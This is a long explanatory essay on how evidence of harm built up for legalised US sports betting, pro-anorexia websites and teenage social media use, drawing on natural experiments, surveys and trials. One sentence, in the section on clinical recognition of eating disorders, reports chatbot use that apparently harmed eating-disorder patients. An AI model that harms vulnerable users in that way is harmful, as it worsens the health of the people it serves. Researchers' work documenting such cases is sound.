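In May 2018 the US Supreme Court struck down a federal law that had kept most states from authorising sports betting. New Jersey allowed online betting that August, Pennsylvania in May 2019 and New York in January 2022, while California and Texas did not legalise it. These differences created a natural experiment, in which researchers can compare changes in a state after its launch with changes over the same months in states without legal betting. If the states had been following similar trends before the launch, any gap that opens afterwards is an estimate of the effect. The exposure was also large. According to *Podcast advertising by online sports betting platforms and alcohol brands, 2024-2025*, 39 states and the District of Columbia allowed some form of sports betting by the end of 2025, and Americans legally bet $166.94 billion that year.

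In early 2025, Atharva Yeola and colleagues reported that Google searches for help with gambling, such as "Am I addicted to gambling?", had risen about 23% nationally since the ruling. In individual states, searches began rising immediately after sports betting opened (New Hampshire Public Radio, 2025), and the largest jumps followed online launches (University of Michigan's Ford School, 2026). In Pennsylvania, searches were 33% above the expected level during the five months when people could bet only in person, and 61% above it after online betting began, according to CBS News.

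Jeremy Kudon, president of the Sports Betting Alliance, a trade group for betting companies, replied that the study measured searches and awareness rather than rates of problem gambling. He is right about what it measured. People may search because they are worried about a relative or have just seen a warning in an advert.

Helpline calls raise similar doubts. Calls to the National Council on Problem Gambling's helplines rose from 32,666 in 2019 to 83,660 in 2023. Taylor and colleagues compared 14 states that legalised online betting with 18 where the rules did not change, and concluded that legalisation increased calls, especially where states also allowed online casinos. In a later version of the paper they estimated the increase at 75%, according to Sports Law Expert's *Sports Betting Boom* (2025). But of seven states whose calls the researchers plotted month by month, only New York had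 a clear jump when online betting began, to about four times the earlier level.

Betting adverts carry the helpline number, so calls can rise because more people know about the service. The council warns against using call numbers to estimate how common problem gambling is. Many callers also have long-standing problems. In *A counselling line for problem and pathological gambling in South Africa*, callers had started gambling an average of seven years before they phoned. If Americans wait a similar time, many of the people who called soon after a launch had a problem before it.

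Evidence from Canada partly weakens the objection about awareness. Ontario opened its market to private online operators in April 2022. *The Rise of Online Betting in Ontario* reports that calls about online gambling then rose significantly, while calls about other games did not. Greater awareness of the helpline should have increased both kinds of call, unless the new adverts mainly reached people who gambled online.

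Financial damage took longer to appear. *The Financial Consequences of Legalized Sports Gambling* (Hollenbeck, Larsen and Proserpio, 2024) used a national sample of about 7 million credit reports. Bankruptcies began to rise only about two years after online betting started. By the third and fourth years, they were as much as 25–30% above the earlier level, which was low, at about 7 people in 10,000 per quarter. A delay is plausible because people usually file for bankruptcy as a last resort.

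The study's result for late credit card payments reversed between versions. In the 2024 working paper, late payments fell in states with online betting, and the researchers suggested that banks had protected themselves by cutting credit limits. In the published version of *The Financial Consequences of Legalized Sports Gambling*, which isolates the effect of adding online betting where people could already bet in person, late payments rose. This result depends too much on the method to be strong evidence. Bankruptcies rose with online betting in both versions.

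Jacob Goss and Daniel Mangrum examined a different set of credit reports for the New York Fed's *Sports Betting Is Everywhere, Especially on Credit Reports* (2026). Before legalisation, 10.7% of people had a debt at least 90 days overdue. Three years after it, legalisation had raised that share by more than half a percentage point. Only about 3% of the population had newly taken up betting, so if the whole increase came from them, their rate of late payment roughly doubled. This is an inference, because the credit reports did not identify who had bet.

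The study's most persuasive evidence comes from counties where betting was still illegal but a legal state was less than fifteen miles away. Some residents crossed the border to bet. Betting in these counties rose about 15% as much as in legal counties, and late payments also rose, but less than in legal counties. A change in the legal state's other laws or welfare system would not easily explain this pattern, although a regional economic problem affecting both sides of the border could.

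Researchers have not found a similar effect on deaths. Taylor and colleagues saw no increase in suicides after legalisation, but a comparison between states could easily miss a small one. They cite research that attributes about 4% of suicides to gambling. If that is right, even a 25% rise in gambling-related suicides would raise the total by only 1%.

Medical records are harder to interpret. Bartelt, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Gambling Disorder Diagnoses Have Risen More Than 60%*, searched the records of more than 197 million American adults. In states where sports betting is now legal, doctors recorded gambling disorder in 3.0 of every 100,000 patients in the first quarter of 2018 and in 4.8 in the first quarter of 2026. In the other states, the rate fell from 3.1 to 2.2. Rates rose roughly in parallel in states that legalised early and in those that legalised late, so the timing does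 not fit an effect of legalisation, even though the contrast between legal and other states suggests one.

The researchers suggest that prediction markets, websites where people bet on future events, may have contributed, since Americans can use them in any state, but then diagnoses should have risen in the other states too. In The New York Sun's *Gambling Disorder Diagnoses Jump 60 Percent in States That Legalized Sports Betting*, the American Gaming Association, the casino industry's trade group, points to more screening and greater awareness of available help. Doctors diagnose so few cases that even a modest change in screening could have a large effect. Fierce Healthcare's *‘The next opioid epidemic’* reports that insurance claims for 2024 included a diagnosis for only 5.85 in 100,000 patients. The National Council on Problem Gambling estimates that about 1% of adults, or 1,000 in 100,000,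 have a severe problem each year.

| Evidence | When it changed after legalisation | When researchers reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Searches for help | Immediately | 2025 |
| Helpline calls | At once in New York, without a clear pattern in six other states | 2024 |
| Bankruptcies | After about two years | 2024 |
| Overdue debts | Gradually, passing half a percentage point after three years | 2026 |
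| Recorded diagnoses | Between 2018 and 2026, but not in step with each state's launch | 2026 |

Searches changed immediately, but the national study of them appeared almost seven years after the ruling. Part of the delay was due to the staggered rollout, since New York, for example, did not open online betting until January 2022. But search data are available almost at once, so researchers could have checked years earlier for changes in the first states to launch.

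### How common it is now

The most ambitious estimates come from a commission on gambling set up by *The Lancet Public Health*, which reported in October 2024. It estimated that 80 million adults worldwide have gambling disorder or problematic gambling, according to the Center for Deployment Psychology's *By the Numbers* (2025). Gambling disorder could affect 15.8% of adults who use online casinos or slots and 8.9% of those who bet on sports, according to the commission's figures in Monash University's *Urgent global action needed on gambling harms, international experts say*. Among adolescents who use the same products, the estimates are 26.4% and 16.3%.

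These percentages describe people who already use the products, so they do not show how many would have had a problem anyway. The global total is also an extrapolation. *The prevalence of gambling and problematic gambling* (2024), a meta-analysis of surveys worldwide, found the highest rates among people who gamble online but described the data as scarce.

In Britain, the estimate depends on the survey. *Predictors of Sports Gambling among College Students* cites the Health Survey for England, which classed 0.5% of adults as problem gamblers in 2018. The Gambling Commission, the industry's regulator, then started a new survey, which put the figure at 2.5% for 2023 and 2.7% for 2024. These figures are about five times higher, but they can't be compared directly with the earlier one because the method changed. Interviewers for the health survey visited people at home and asked about their health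 in general. The regulator writes to households inviting them to fill in a questionnaire about gambling, usually online, and only about one in five responds.

Gamblers are probably more willing than other people to answer a survey about gambling, which would make the new figure too high. People may also admit more on a private form than with an interviewer or a spouse in the room, which would make the old figure too low. Patrick Sturgis, a survey expert at the London School of Economics who reviewed the new survey in 2024, praised its design but warned that it might substantially overstate the problem. The true figure may lie between the two, and the difference between them is not reliable evidence of a trend.

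American figures have the same weakness. The University of Maryland, Baltimore's *Disordering Gambling Rises in Maryland After Mobile Sports Betting Legalization* reports a rise in disordered gambling from 4% to 5.7% of the state's residents. The later figure comes from a survey of more than 3,600 people in mid-2024, about a year and a half after mobile betting began there. A simple random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 0.8 points either way, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the rise if the earlier survey was similar. *The expansion of gambling across the Americas poses risks to mental health* gives a rate of 3.8% for Illinois and describes it as markedly higher than the global average. But in the National Council on Problem Gambling's national surveys, the share of adults who reported at least one sign of problem gambling "many times" in the past year fell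 from 11% in 2021 to 8% in 2024, while betting continued to grow.

### More gambling disorder, or a different kind of harm?

Online gambling may have created new cases. The New York Fed researchers found that betting grew mainly because more people took part, rather than because existing bettors deposited more. If online betting had just replaced older kinds of gambling, casinos should have lost customers, but the later version of Taylor and colleagues' study suggests that it may even have helped them. However, their measure of casino spending mostly captures hotel rooms, meals and shows, so it is an imperfect guide to how much people gambled there. Taylor and colleagues also found that low-income gamblers were the most likely to start spending a large share of their income on betting after legalisation.

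On the other reading, about as many people have a gambling disorder as before, but more of them now gamble online. The older British household surveys support this view, since their prevalence estimates stayed between about 0.5% and 0.9% from 1999 to 2018, while online gambling grew from almost nothing into a mass market. In *We Might Have a Sports Gambling Problem*, Whelan, Pfund and Ginley (2024) complain of considerable public speculation that sports betting causes new and greater harm than other gambling, and say that researchers first need a precise definition of it.

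The people who seek help may also be getting younger. In *Korea steps up support for teens with gambling addictions*, Lee (2026) reports that teenagers made up 6.2% of users of the South Korean national agency's gambling treatment services in 2021 and 24.3% in 2025. More teenagers may have a gambling problem, but the government also surveys pupils every year to find those at risk and refers some of them for help, which could explain part of the rise. Loot boxes, the random prizes that players can buy in some video games, also make it harder to separate gambling from gaming in this age group.

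The financial evidence is stronger than the evidence on prevalence. Two teams using different credit records found that debts worsened after American states legalised betting, and one of them found the same pattern in neighbouring counties. Debts could worsen without any increase in the number of people who meet four of the nine criteria. A problem gambler who once had to travel to a casino can now lose a month's wages in an evening at home, but a survey that counts cases would record no change.

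## Pro-anorexia websites: public alarm within a few years, evidence much later

The first pro-anorexia websites appeared in the late 1990s. Members called them "pro-ana", and similar "pro-mia" sites were for people with bulimia, an illness in which people binge and then purge. Yahoo was deleting pro-anorexia sites by July 2001, but nobody published an experiment on their effects until 2006.

### What the sites offered

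*E-Ana and e-Mia* (Borzekowski, Schenk and colleagues, 2010) gave the fullest description of the content, based on 180 active sites. Of these, 91% were open to the public and 79% had interactive features such as forums. "Thinspiration", pictures and writing intended to inspire weight loss, appeared on 85%, and much of it was photographs of very thin models and celebrities. Explicit suggestions for disordered eating appeared on 83%, and some sites also advised members on hiding the illness from relatives and doctors.

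Members also found company there. Salon's *The winner dies* (2001) describes teenage girls who wrote about their parents' divorces, their loneliness and their suicide attempts, and received affectionate replies. They also competed to be the thinnest.

Many sites had mixed content. Borzekowski and colleagues found recovery information or links on 38% of them, and fewer than 20% portrayed disordered eating as a lifestyle choice, according to Digitale's *First large-scale analysis of pro-eating disorder websites* (2010). The researchers rated 24% of the sites 4 or 5 on a five-point scale of harm, but they based the ratings on their own judgement and did not test them on users. Rebecka Peebles, the study's senior author, thought the mixture reflected the patients, who want to recover on some days and not on others.

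### The alarm of 2001

Women's eNews' *Web Opens Window on Eating Disorders* (2003) dates the first pro-anorexia sites to about 1999. Yahoo had launched its Clubs service a year earlier, according to the World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Pro-Ana and Pro-Mia Timeline*, and anyone could use it to start a group on any subject. The psychotherapist Steven Levenkron told Salon that patients in hospital programmes had long taught one another new symptoms, which he called "symptom pooling". Online, a patient could find thousands of others with anorexia instead of the few she might meet on a ward.

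Salon's article of 23 July 2001 described dozens of pro-anorexia clubs on Yahoo. Three days later an American charity, the National Association of Anorexia Nervosa and Associated Disorders, asked Yahoo's chief executive to remove them. Time's *Anorexia Goes High Tech* reported that 21 of an estimated 115 had gone by 30 July. Yahoo denied acting because of the charity's letter and said it was enforcing its existing terms of service. But a spokeswoman for Yahoo Australia and New Zealand told Carter, of the *New Zealand Herald*, that the company did not patrol its clubs and looked at them only when a user reported one. Complaints or press coverage therefore probably prompted the removals.

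*The Oprah Winfrey Show* discussed the sites that October. The Academy for Eating Disorders, the largest professional body in the field, noted in an undated statement, *Pro-Anorexia Websites*, that Yahoo had removed many of the sites but other hosts, including MSN, had not.

Yahoo's evidence in 2001 was the sites' content and therapists' opinions about it. By 2003 there were also clinical anecdotes. Carolyn Costin, who ran a treatment centre in Los Angeles, told Women's eNews that she had learned of the sites from clients, who said members had urged them to stay and not go into treatment. Because anorexia can be fatal, a company can reasonably remove advice on self-starvation without waiting for a clinical trial. But nobody knew how many visitors the sites had harmed, or whether removing them would help. Maria Mastronardi, a communications researcher at the University of Illinois, was already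 calling the reaction a "moral panic".

Publicity may also have brought the sites new visitors. The anthropologist Megan Warin refused to be interviewed by Salon because she knew people with anorexia who had not heard of the sites and would use them if they did. In a 2006 survey of users, 25% said they had first learned of the sites by reading about them. Google searches for "pro-ana" peaked in July 2004, three years after Yahoo's first removals, but Google's public data begin in January 2004 and would not show an earlier peak.

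### The first studies of patients

Research began to appear in the mid-2000s. The sociologists Fox, Ward and O'Rourke observed one site for seven months in 2003 and reported their findings in *Pro-anorexia, Weight-loss Drugs and the Internet* (2005). They wanted to understand how members saw their illness, and their study could not measure whether the site made anyone worse.

In December 2006 Jenny Wilson, Peebles and colleagues at Stanford published the first survey of patients and their parents. They wrote to the families of almost 700 people whom a children's hospital had assessed for an eating disorder between 1997 and 2004, but only 76 patients and 106 parents replied. According to HealthDay, 35.5% of the patients had visited pro-eating-disorder sites and 41% had visited sites meant to promote recovery.

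Among those who had used the pro-disorder sites, 96% said they had learned new ways to lose weight or purge, though this group included only about 27 people. Nearly half of those who had visited recovery sites also reported learning such methods there, according to the Honolulu Advertiser, so a site's stated purpose did not reliably indicate what patients learned from it.

HealthDay also reported that the sites prolonged patients' illnesses. The survey could not establish this, because patients who had been ill longer had also had more time to find the sites.

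Slightly more than half of the parents surveyed knew that pro-anorexia websites existed, but only 27.6% had discussed them with their child, according to CBS News.

### Twenty-five minutes of exposure

Surveys could not separate the effects of the sites from those of the illness that led people to them, so Anna Bardone-Cone and Kamila Cass, psychologists at the University of Missouri, ran an experiment. They published a pilot study of 24 women, *Investigating the impact of pro-anorexia websites*, in 2006 and a larger version in 2007.

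*Pondering Pro-Anorexia Websites* (Eating Disorders Review, 2007) describes an experiment in which researchers looked at more than 300 real pro-anorexia sites and built a typical one. They randomly assigned 235 female students to look at one of three websites for 25 minutes. Of these, 84 saw the pro-anorexia site, 76 saw a fashion site with average-sized models, and 75 saw a site about home décor.

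Afterwards, the women who had seen the pro-anorexia site were in a worse mood than the others, had lower social self-esteem and felt less confident about their appearance. They also saw themselves as heavier and expected to exercise more and think more about their weight over the next day or so. The researchers found little sign that the effect depended on traits measured beforehand, such as existing eating problems.

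Because the students were randomly assigned to sites, the experiment is good evidence that the content caused these immediate reactions. It is much weaker evidence about anorexia, which develops over months and can last for years. The students looked at the site once, at a researcher's request, and had no relationship with its members. The main results were feelings and intentions, which may have faded within hours. Repeated visits might have a larger effect, or a smaller one if users get used to the pictures.

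A 19-year-old member had told Salon that the sites were no more harmful than a copy of *Vogue*. The experiment also could not test her claim, because the fashion site it used for comparison featured average-sized models.

A later experiment came closer to measuring behaviour. Jett, LaPorte and Wanchisn reported in 2010 that 84% of the students who viewed pro-eating-disorder sites ate less in the following week. Three weeks after the experiment, 24% said they were still using weight-control strategies from the sites. Eating less for a few weeks is more worrying than a bad mood, but it is not an eating disorder, and the participants did not have eating disorders.

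*A Meta-Analysis Examining the Influence of Pro-Eating Disorder Websites on Body Image* (Rodgers, Lowy and colleagues, 2016) found only nine studies to review, about seventeen years after the first sites appeared. It reported the results as an effect size, *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of scores.

| Outcome | Studies | Effect size (*d*) | *p*-value |
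|---|---|---|---|
| Dissatisfaction with one's body | 5 | 0.41 | 0.003 |
| Dieting | 6 | 0.68 | Below 0.001 |
| Negative mood | 3 | 1.00 | Below 0.001 |
| Bulimic symptoms | 4 | 0.22 | 0.73 |

If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.68 means that the average exposed person scores higher on dieting than about 75% of unexposed people, which is a substantial difference. The largest effect, on mood, comes from only three studies. The result for bulimic symptoms is too imprecise to show whether there is harm.

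Rodgers and colleagues concluded that the sites needed enforceable regulation. Their results support concern about body image and dieting, but none of the four outcomes was a new case of anorexia. They also accepted any study of the relationship between exposure and eating problems, a looser standard than accepting only experiments.

*Risk factors for eating disorders*, a 2023 review, describes a meta-analysis of laboratory studies in which pictures of idealised bodies from ordinary media caused a small, statistically non-significant increase in body dissatisfaction. The effect was greater among people at high risk of an eating disorder, who are also most likely to look for pro-anorexia sites.

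### Which came first, the illness or the website?

The largest survey of users, reported in *Disordered Eating in a Digital Age* (Peebles, Wilson and colleagues, 2012), recruited 1,291 adults through links on the sites. On average, participants said their eating disorder had begun at age 14.3 and that they had first visited a pro-eating-disorder site at 18.9. The researchers suggested that visiting the sites was a consequence of the illness rather than a cause.

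The participants' age weakens this argument. They were 22 on average when they answered in mid-2006, so a typical participant turned 14 in about 1998, when hardly any such sites existed, and could not easily have found one before she became ill. Girls who grew up with the sites may have found them before becoming ill.

Heavier users were more seriously ill. People who had visited at least daily for a year or more scored 4.89 on a standard eating-disorder questionnaire that runs from 0 to 6, compared with 4.00 for light users. The sites may have made heavy users worse, or the sickest people may have visited most often. *How Perfectionism and Eating Disorder Symptoms Contribute to Searching Weight-Loss Information*, published in 2019, suggests that symptoms may lead people to search more.

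A survey of 1,575 girls and young women by Harper, Sperry and Thompson, published in 2008, gives some support to that second explanation. Visitors to pro-eating-disorder sites had a worse body image than participants who had visited neither those sites nor recovery sites, but did not differ from participants who had visited only recovery sites. We would expect this pattern if people with a poor body image look for both kinds of site, even if neither kind does any harm.

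Visits were also far more common than anorexia. In a 2009 survey of 711 Flemish pupils aged 13 to 17, 12.6% of the girls and 5.9% of the boys had ever visited a pro-anorexia site. Anorexia affects about 1% of young women, so most girls who visit cannot go on to develop it. The sites could still harm a few vulnerable visitors, but finding out how many would require following a large group from before their first visit.

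In *Psychological Impact of Pro-Anorexia and Pro-Eating Disorder Websites on Adolescent Females* (2021), Mento, Silvestri and colleagues reviewed 12 studies published between 2015 and 2020 and complained that there was still little empirical research. Their conclusions conflict. They write in the abstract that the sites play an important role in the origin of anorexia and bulimia, but they conclude in the closing section that the sites can encourage eating disorders without causing them, which fits the evidence better.

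### Support and belonging

Many users valued the sites for reasons other than weight loss. In the survey by Peebles and colleagues, 61% had felt very or extremely supported by pro-eating-disorder sites in the past month. Of those who also used recovery sites, only 16% felt that supported by the recovery sites. The researchers recruited through pro-eating-disorder sites, so their sample probably favored people who liked those sites. Only 13% of participants were in treatment, and two-thirds had never been treated, so many had little professional support to compare with the sites.

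The sites could both support and harm the same person. In the same survey, 61% had at some point used a new method of losing weight or purging after visiting.

Members' accounts differ too. The women Fox and colleagues studied described anorexia as a source of stability and the site as a place where nobody judged them. Shannon Bonnette, who had been ill for 16 years, told Women's eNews the sites had helped her recover, because she saw other members reach their target weight and become more miserable, and heard that some had died. Katie, an 18-year-old who had already recovered, told Salon she valued talking to people who understood her, but that finding the group while she was ill would have made her much worse.

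Osler and Krueger (2021) argue in *ProAna Worlds* that belonging explains why people stay after they have learned all the sites can teach them. They describe the communities as echo chambers, groups that teach their members to distrust outsiders. When a parent or doctor urges a member to eat, she may take it as proof that outsiders do not understand her, and resisting them shows the group her commitment. If Osler and Krueger are right, the support that members value also makes it harder to leave.

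### Did bans reduce the content or move it?

The movement continued after Yahoo's removals. *Alarming Engagements* (2014) describes sites that kept reappearing in different forms after the large hosts began closing them in 2001. Microsoft later removed four sites in Spain after complaints that they endangered girls' lives, according to Our Bodies Ourselves' *Disturbing Pro-Eating Disorder Websites Persist*.

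A Dutch blog host, punt.nl, tried warnings instead. From October 2006, it showed visitors to pro-anorexia blogs a critical message and links to recovery sites before letting them in. About a third of 530,000 visitors turned back. The warning probably discouraged some casual visitors, but the number of such blogs on the service still grew tenfold during the study.

Pro-anorexia content moved to social media along with its users. In 2012 Tumblr, Pinterest and Instagram all introduced rules or restrictions against it. Stevie Chancellor and colleagues studied the effect on Instagram in a 2016 paper based on 2.5 million posts from 2011 to 2014. Instagram had blocked searches for some tags, and users responded by changing the spelling. Posts with the altered tags attracted 15–30% more participation and support, and their content was more extreme. This is good evidence that the ban displaced content,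 but not that it made things worse overall. The most committed users were probably the most likely to adopt the new spellings, and the researchers could not count people who never found the content because of the ban.

Arguing with users may not work either. *Pro-Anorexia and Pro-Recovery Photo Sharing* (Yom-Tov, Fernandez-Luque and colleagues, 2012) followed 491 Flickr users, some of whom supported anorexia and others recovery. Among the pro-anorexia users, 46% of those who received comments from the recovery side stopped posting such pictures, compared with 61% of those who did not. The researchers concluded that criticism hardened people's views, which fits Osler and Krueger's account. But the most committed users may simply have attracted more criticism.

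*Inducing Behavioral Change in Seekers of Pro-Anorexia Content Using Internet Advertisements* (Yom-Tov, Brunstein-Klomek and colleagues, 2018) describes a randomised trial that tested whether adverts could redirect people searching for such content. For about three weeks in 2016, the researchers showed adverts to Americans who searched Bing for related terms. Some adverts led to official health sites and others to a pro-anorexia forum that an earlier study had linked to less harmful behaviour than similar forums. Searches for pro-anorexia content then fell by 34% among people who saw the forum's adverts and by 15% among those who saw the official ones, but rose by 57% among people who saw neither.

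Basing a policy on this result would be risky. The forum group had only 87 people, and across the whole trial people clicked on the adverts 217 times in 25,554 displays. Some people may have stopped searching because they had found the forum. The trial also measured searches, not health.

By 2021, according to Osler and Krueger, the movement had spread to Instagram and TikTok, where posts are more visual and easier for outsiders to see than those on the old password-protected forums. *Problematic internet use and its relationship with eating disorders*, a study published in January 2025, notes that a few searches on some social media can turn up such content, sometimes disguised as ordinary weight-loss advice. The study set out to examine how users reach the material and how it affects patients, much the same questions the Stanford team had asked almost twenty years earlier.

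Governments have acted on the risk without waiting for an answer. Israel passed a law in 2012 that requires fashion models to have a minimum body mass index and advertisers to label pictures retouched to make models look thinner, but it does not cover pro-anorexia sites. Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 does, and it places content that promotes eating disorders in the same category as pornography and content that encourages suicide. Since July 2025, services that allow such content and that children are likely to use have had to prevent children from encountering it, though adults can still see it.

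### Recognition without a new diagnosis

Anorexia was already a diagnosis, so a separate one for patients who used these sites would have added little to their treatment. To recognise the harm, clinicians had to learn that the sites existed and ask patients whether they used them.

Published clinical advice came fairly quickly, about eight years after the first pro-anorexia sites appeared, although it rested on one small patient survey and experiments with students. In 2007 Eating Disorders Review suggested that clinicians discuss the sites' negative effects with any client who visited them, and that parents keep the home computer in a shared room. Harshbarger and colleagues published an article in 2009 on what clinicians should know about the sites, and Peebles repeated the message in 2010.

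The harm was also harder to count because clinicians recorded it under an existing diagnosis. ICD-11 lets them record gambling disorder as online but has no such option for anorexia, so the number of diagnoses cannot show how many patients used the sites. Clinicians' notes can include this information, but only if the patient brings it up or somebody asks. Danish researchers later used clinical notes to find eating-disorder cases among patients whose chatbot use seemed to have harmed them.

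How clinicians ask may also matter. Osler and Krueger argue that treatment should address both patients' beliefs about food and the trust and belonging they find in these communities. A therapist who begins by condemning the site risks sounding like the outsiders its members have warned the patient about.

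## Social media and teenagers: a large literature without agreement

In April 2011 the American Academy of Pediatrics, the main professional body for children's doctors in the United States, warned its members about "Facebook depression", which it described as depression that develops when children and teenagers spend a great deal of time on social media. The warning came early, less than five years after Facebook opened to the general public, but the Academy had little evidence for it and relied partly on newspaper articles. When Lauren Jelenchick and colleagues tested the idea on 190 university students in 2013, they found no link between depression and time spent on social networks.

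Fifteen years after the warning, researchers have published hundreds of studies and still disagree about whether social media has made teenagers more depressed.

### The rise in teenage depression

American teenagers' mental health began to worsen soon after the Academy's warning. In a national household survey, about 8% of 12- to 17-year-olds had an episode of major depression in 2011, 13% in 2017 and 20% in 2021. In a separate survey of school pupils, 42% reported persistent sadness or hopelessness in 2021, 1.5 times the share in 2011 (Nagata, Otmar and colleagues, 2025, *Social Media Use and Depressive Symptoms During Early Adolescence*). Emergency visits for self-harm among girls aged 10 to 14 nearly tripled between 2009 and 2015.

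Part of the increase may come from better detection. Adriana Corredor-Waldron and Janet Currie studied hospital records in New Jersey and attributed much of a rise in girls' suicide-related visits to new screening advice and coding rules. But screening cannot explain why suicides among 10- to 14-year-olds also nearly tripled between 2007 and 2017.

In August 2017 the psychologist Jean Twenge suggested smartphones as an explanation in her *Atlantic* article "Have Smartphones Destroyed a Generation?" She placed the turning point around 2012, when the share of Americans with a smartphone passed 50%. The Institute for Family Studies' *Six facts about screens and teen mental health* makes a similar case. It notes that self-harm and suicide rose most among girls aged 10 to 14, who are unlikely to despair over income inequality or student debt. That is a fair objection to those two explanations,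 but there are many other possible explanations.

The timing also varies between countries. In Norway the share of girls with depressive symptoms rose fastest between 2006 and 2012, from 16.7% to 22.3%, according to *Time trends in self-reported depressive symptoms, prescription of antidepressants, sedatives and hypnotics*. Most of that rise came before Twenge's turning point, although Facebook was already spreading. Two trends rising together are weak evidence that one causes the other, so researchers soon turned to surveys that measured both technology use and mood in the same teenagers.

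### Opposite conclusions from the same surveys

Twenge and three colleagues published an analysis of two large American surveys in late 2017. Teenagers who spent more time on screens reported more symptoms of depression, and social media use was linked to these symptoms among girls. The links were statistically significant but small, as the review *The associations between screen time and mental health in adolescents* notes. Twenge also reported the results as differences in risk, which sound more serious. *Digital Media Use and Screen Time Exposure Among Youths* cites her finding that teenagers who used electronic devices more than three hours a day were 34% more likely than light users to report at least one suicide-related outcome, such as having made a plan.

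Amy Orben, then a doctoral student at Oxford, criticised the 2017 analysis on her blog. She and Andrew Przybylski, who had also tested the criteria for gaming disorder, then reanalysed both American surveys and a British one. Their paper, *The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use* (2019), covered 355,358 teenagers. Researchers who use such surveys have to choose which questions measure well-being, which measure technology use and which other factors to adjust for. Orben and Przybylski tried to run every defensible combination of these choices and report the whole range of results, a method called specification curve analysis.

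Orben gives the details in *Improving Transparency*, a chapter of her thesis. The figures in the table are standardised, so a value of −0.035 means that teenagers whose technology use is one standard deviation (the typical spread of scores) above average have well-being scores 0.035 standard deviations lower.

| Survey | Defensible analyses | Typical result, all technology | Typical result, social media only |
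|---|---|---|---|
| Youth Risk Behavior Survey (US) | 372 | −0.035 | Not asked separately |
| Monitoring the Future (US) | 40,966 | −0.005 | −0.031 |
| Millennium Cohort Study (UK) | About 604 million, of which 20,004 were run | −0.032 | −0.056 |

Technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being, which Orben and Przybylski thought was probably too little to justify a change in policy. In the first American survey, bullying was linked to low well-being more than four times as strongly as technology use was. In the British survey, wearing glasses was also more strongly linked to low well-being than technology use was. Orben also found that, for social media in Monitoring the Future, Twenge's analytical choices gave a more negative result than about 88% of the alternatives.

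Twenge, Jonathan Haidt and two colleagues replied in a 2020 letter, *Underestimating digital media harm*. Haidt, a social psychologist at New York University, has since become the best-known advocate of the case against social media. He and his collaborators object to analyses that combine, for example, social media with television, or girls with boys. The table partly supports them, since the link is stronger for social media than for technology in general, though still small.

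They also prefer to compare heavy users with light ones. *The Case Against Social Media*, published in After Babel, the newsletter Haidt runs with his colleague Zach Rausch, cites a study by Yvonne Kelly and colleagues of 10,904 fourteen-year-olds in the same British survey. Those who used social media for five hours a day or more were about twice as likely to have depression as those who used it for less than an hour. Among girls, the ratio was 2.65.

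Haidt and his supporters emphasize that heavy social media users have about twice the risk of depression, while his critics emphasize that social media use explains very little of the variation in depression among teenagers. Both findings can be correct. If a tenth of teenagers are heavy users and 30% of them are depressed, compared with 15% of everyone else, heavy use explains only about 1.5% of the variation.

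The choice of adjustments matters at least as much. In the British survey, the typical result for all technology was −0.068 without adjustments and −0.005 after adjusting for factors including family income, the mother's mental health, closeness to parents and attitude to school. If an unhappy home drives teenagers online and also makes them depressed, researchers should adjust for it, and almost no link remains. But if social media makes teenagers withdraw from their parents or dislike school, adjusting for those things hides part of the harm. Researchers cannot tell which is happening from a survey taken at one moment.

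The British results also depended on who rated the teenagers' well-being. Heavier users had lower well-being when teenagers rated themselves, but the link disappeared when parents rated them. Parents may miss their children's distress, or a teenager in a gloomy mood may answer every question more negatively, including the one about time online.

Both sides relied on hours of use, which is a crude measure. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre asked whether a few hours of schoolwork on a computer were the same as a few hours of scrolling through social media at ten at night.

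### Facebook's arrival at American colleges

The best causal evidence comes from Facebook's first two years. The site opened at Harvard in February 2004 and then spread to other colleges in stages. In a 2022 paper, Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin matched these dates to a national survey of students' health. They compared colleges that had just gained access with colleges that did not yet have it, a method later used to study sports betting.

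Facebook's arrival worsened students' mental health by about 0.085 standard deviations on a combined index. Reports of severe depression rose by about 7% from earlier levels, and reports of anxiety disorders by about 20%. The researchers thought the most likely reason was that students compared themselves unfavourably with their peers.

This design avoids the problem that unhappy people may choose to spend more time online, because students did not decide when their college got access. It also captures effects on a whole community, including students who did not join. But the students were mostly 18 or older, and the Facebook of 2004 and 2005 was a website of profiles that they opened on a computer. It had no "like" button and, until September 2006, no news feed. The study is good evidence that a social network can harm young adults' mental health, but it cannot show how much Instagram or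 TikTok affects a 13-year-old with a phone.

Later natural experiments used the spread of broadband internet. After Babel lists studies from Germany, Italy, Spain and the United States in which mental health worsened as broadband arrived, especially among young women and girls. Some usefully include teenagers, but broadband also brought games, pornography and streaming video, so the studies cannot isolate the effect of social media.

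### Paying people to log off

Other researchers have paid people to stop using social media. Hunt Allcott and colleagues randomly assigned American Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks before the 2018 elections. Well-being improved by about 0.09 standard deviations. In a trial of more than 35,000 users before the 2020 election, six weeks without Facebook improved emotional state by 0.06 standard deviations and six weeks without Instagram improved it by 0.04. The Instagram effect was concentrated among women under 25.

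After Babel cites a 2025 meta-analysis by Burnell and colleagues of 32 experiments in which people cut down their social media use, and describes the fall in symptoms of depression and anxiety as substantial. Most of the experiments lasted only a week or two. Participants also know whether they have cut down, and those who expect to feel better may say they do.

The trials could also underestimate the harm. A student who is the only one to quit Instagram may miss invitations and jokes. If the whole school quit, that student's friends would be free to meet in person. Haidt and those who agree with him emphasize this point. It is plausible, but short trials in which participants quit individually cannot test it.

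The most serious limitation is the age of the participants. *Understanding the impact of smartphones and social media on children* (2026), a report for the British government's science and technology department (DSIT), looked for experiments that had reduced healthy adolescents' time on social media to see whether their mental health improved, and found none. Adults who are willing to deactivate an account for money are a poor substitute for 13-year-olds, who may be more sensitive to what their peers think of them.

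### Following teenagers over time

Nagata, Otmar and colleagues used data from a longitudinal study that followed 11,876 American children for three years from age 9 or 10, into their early teens. They compared each child with his or her own average rather than with other children, so stable differences between families could not explain the results. When children used social media more than was usual for them, their symptoms of depression tended to be higher a year later. A rise in symptoms did not predict more use.

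In *How do social media use, gaming frequency, and internalizing symptoms*, Cheng, Panayiotou and colleagues (2025) applied the same type of model to 25,629 pupils in Greater Manchester, who were about 12 and a half at the start. Girls who spent more time on social media than other girls had more symptoms of anxiety and depression. But when a pupil's use rose, their symptoms did not rise a year later, whether they were a girl or a boy.

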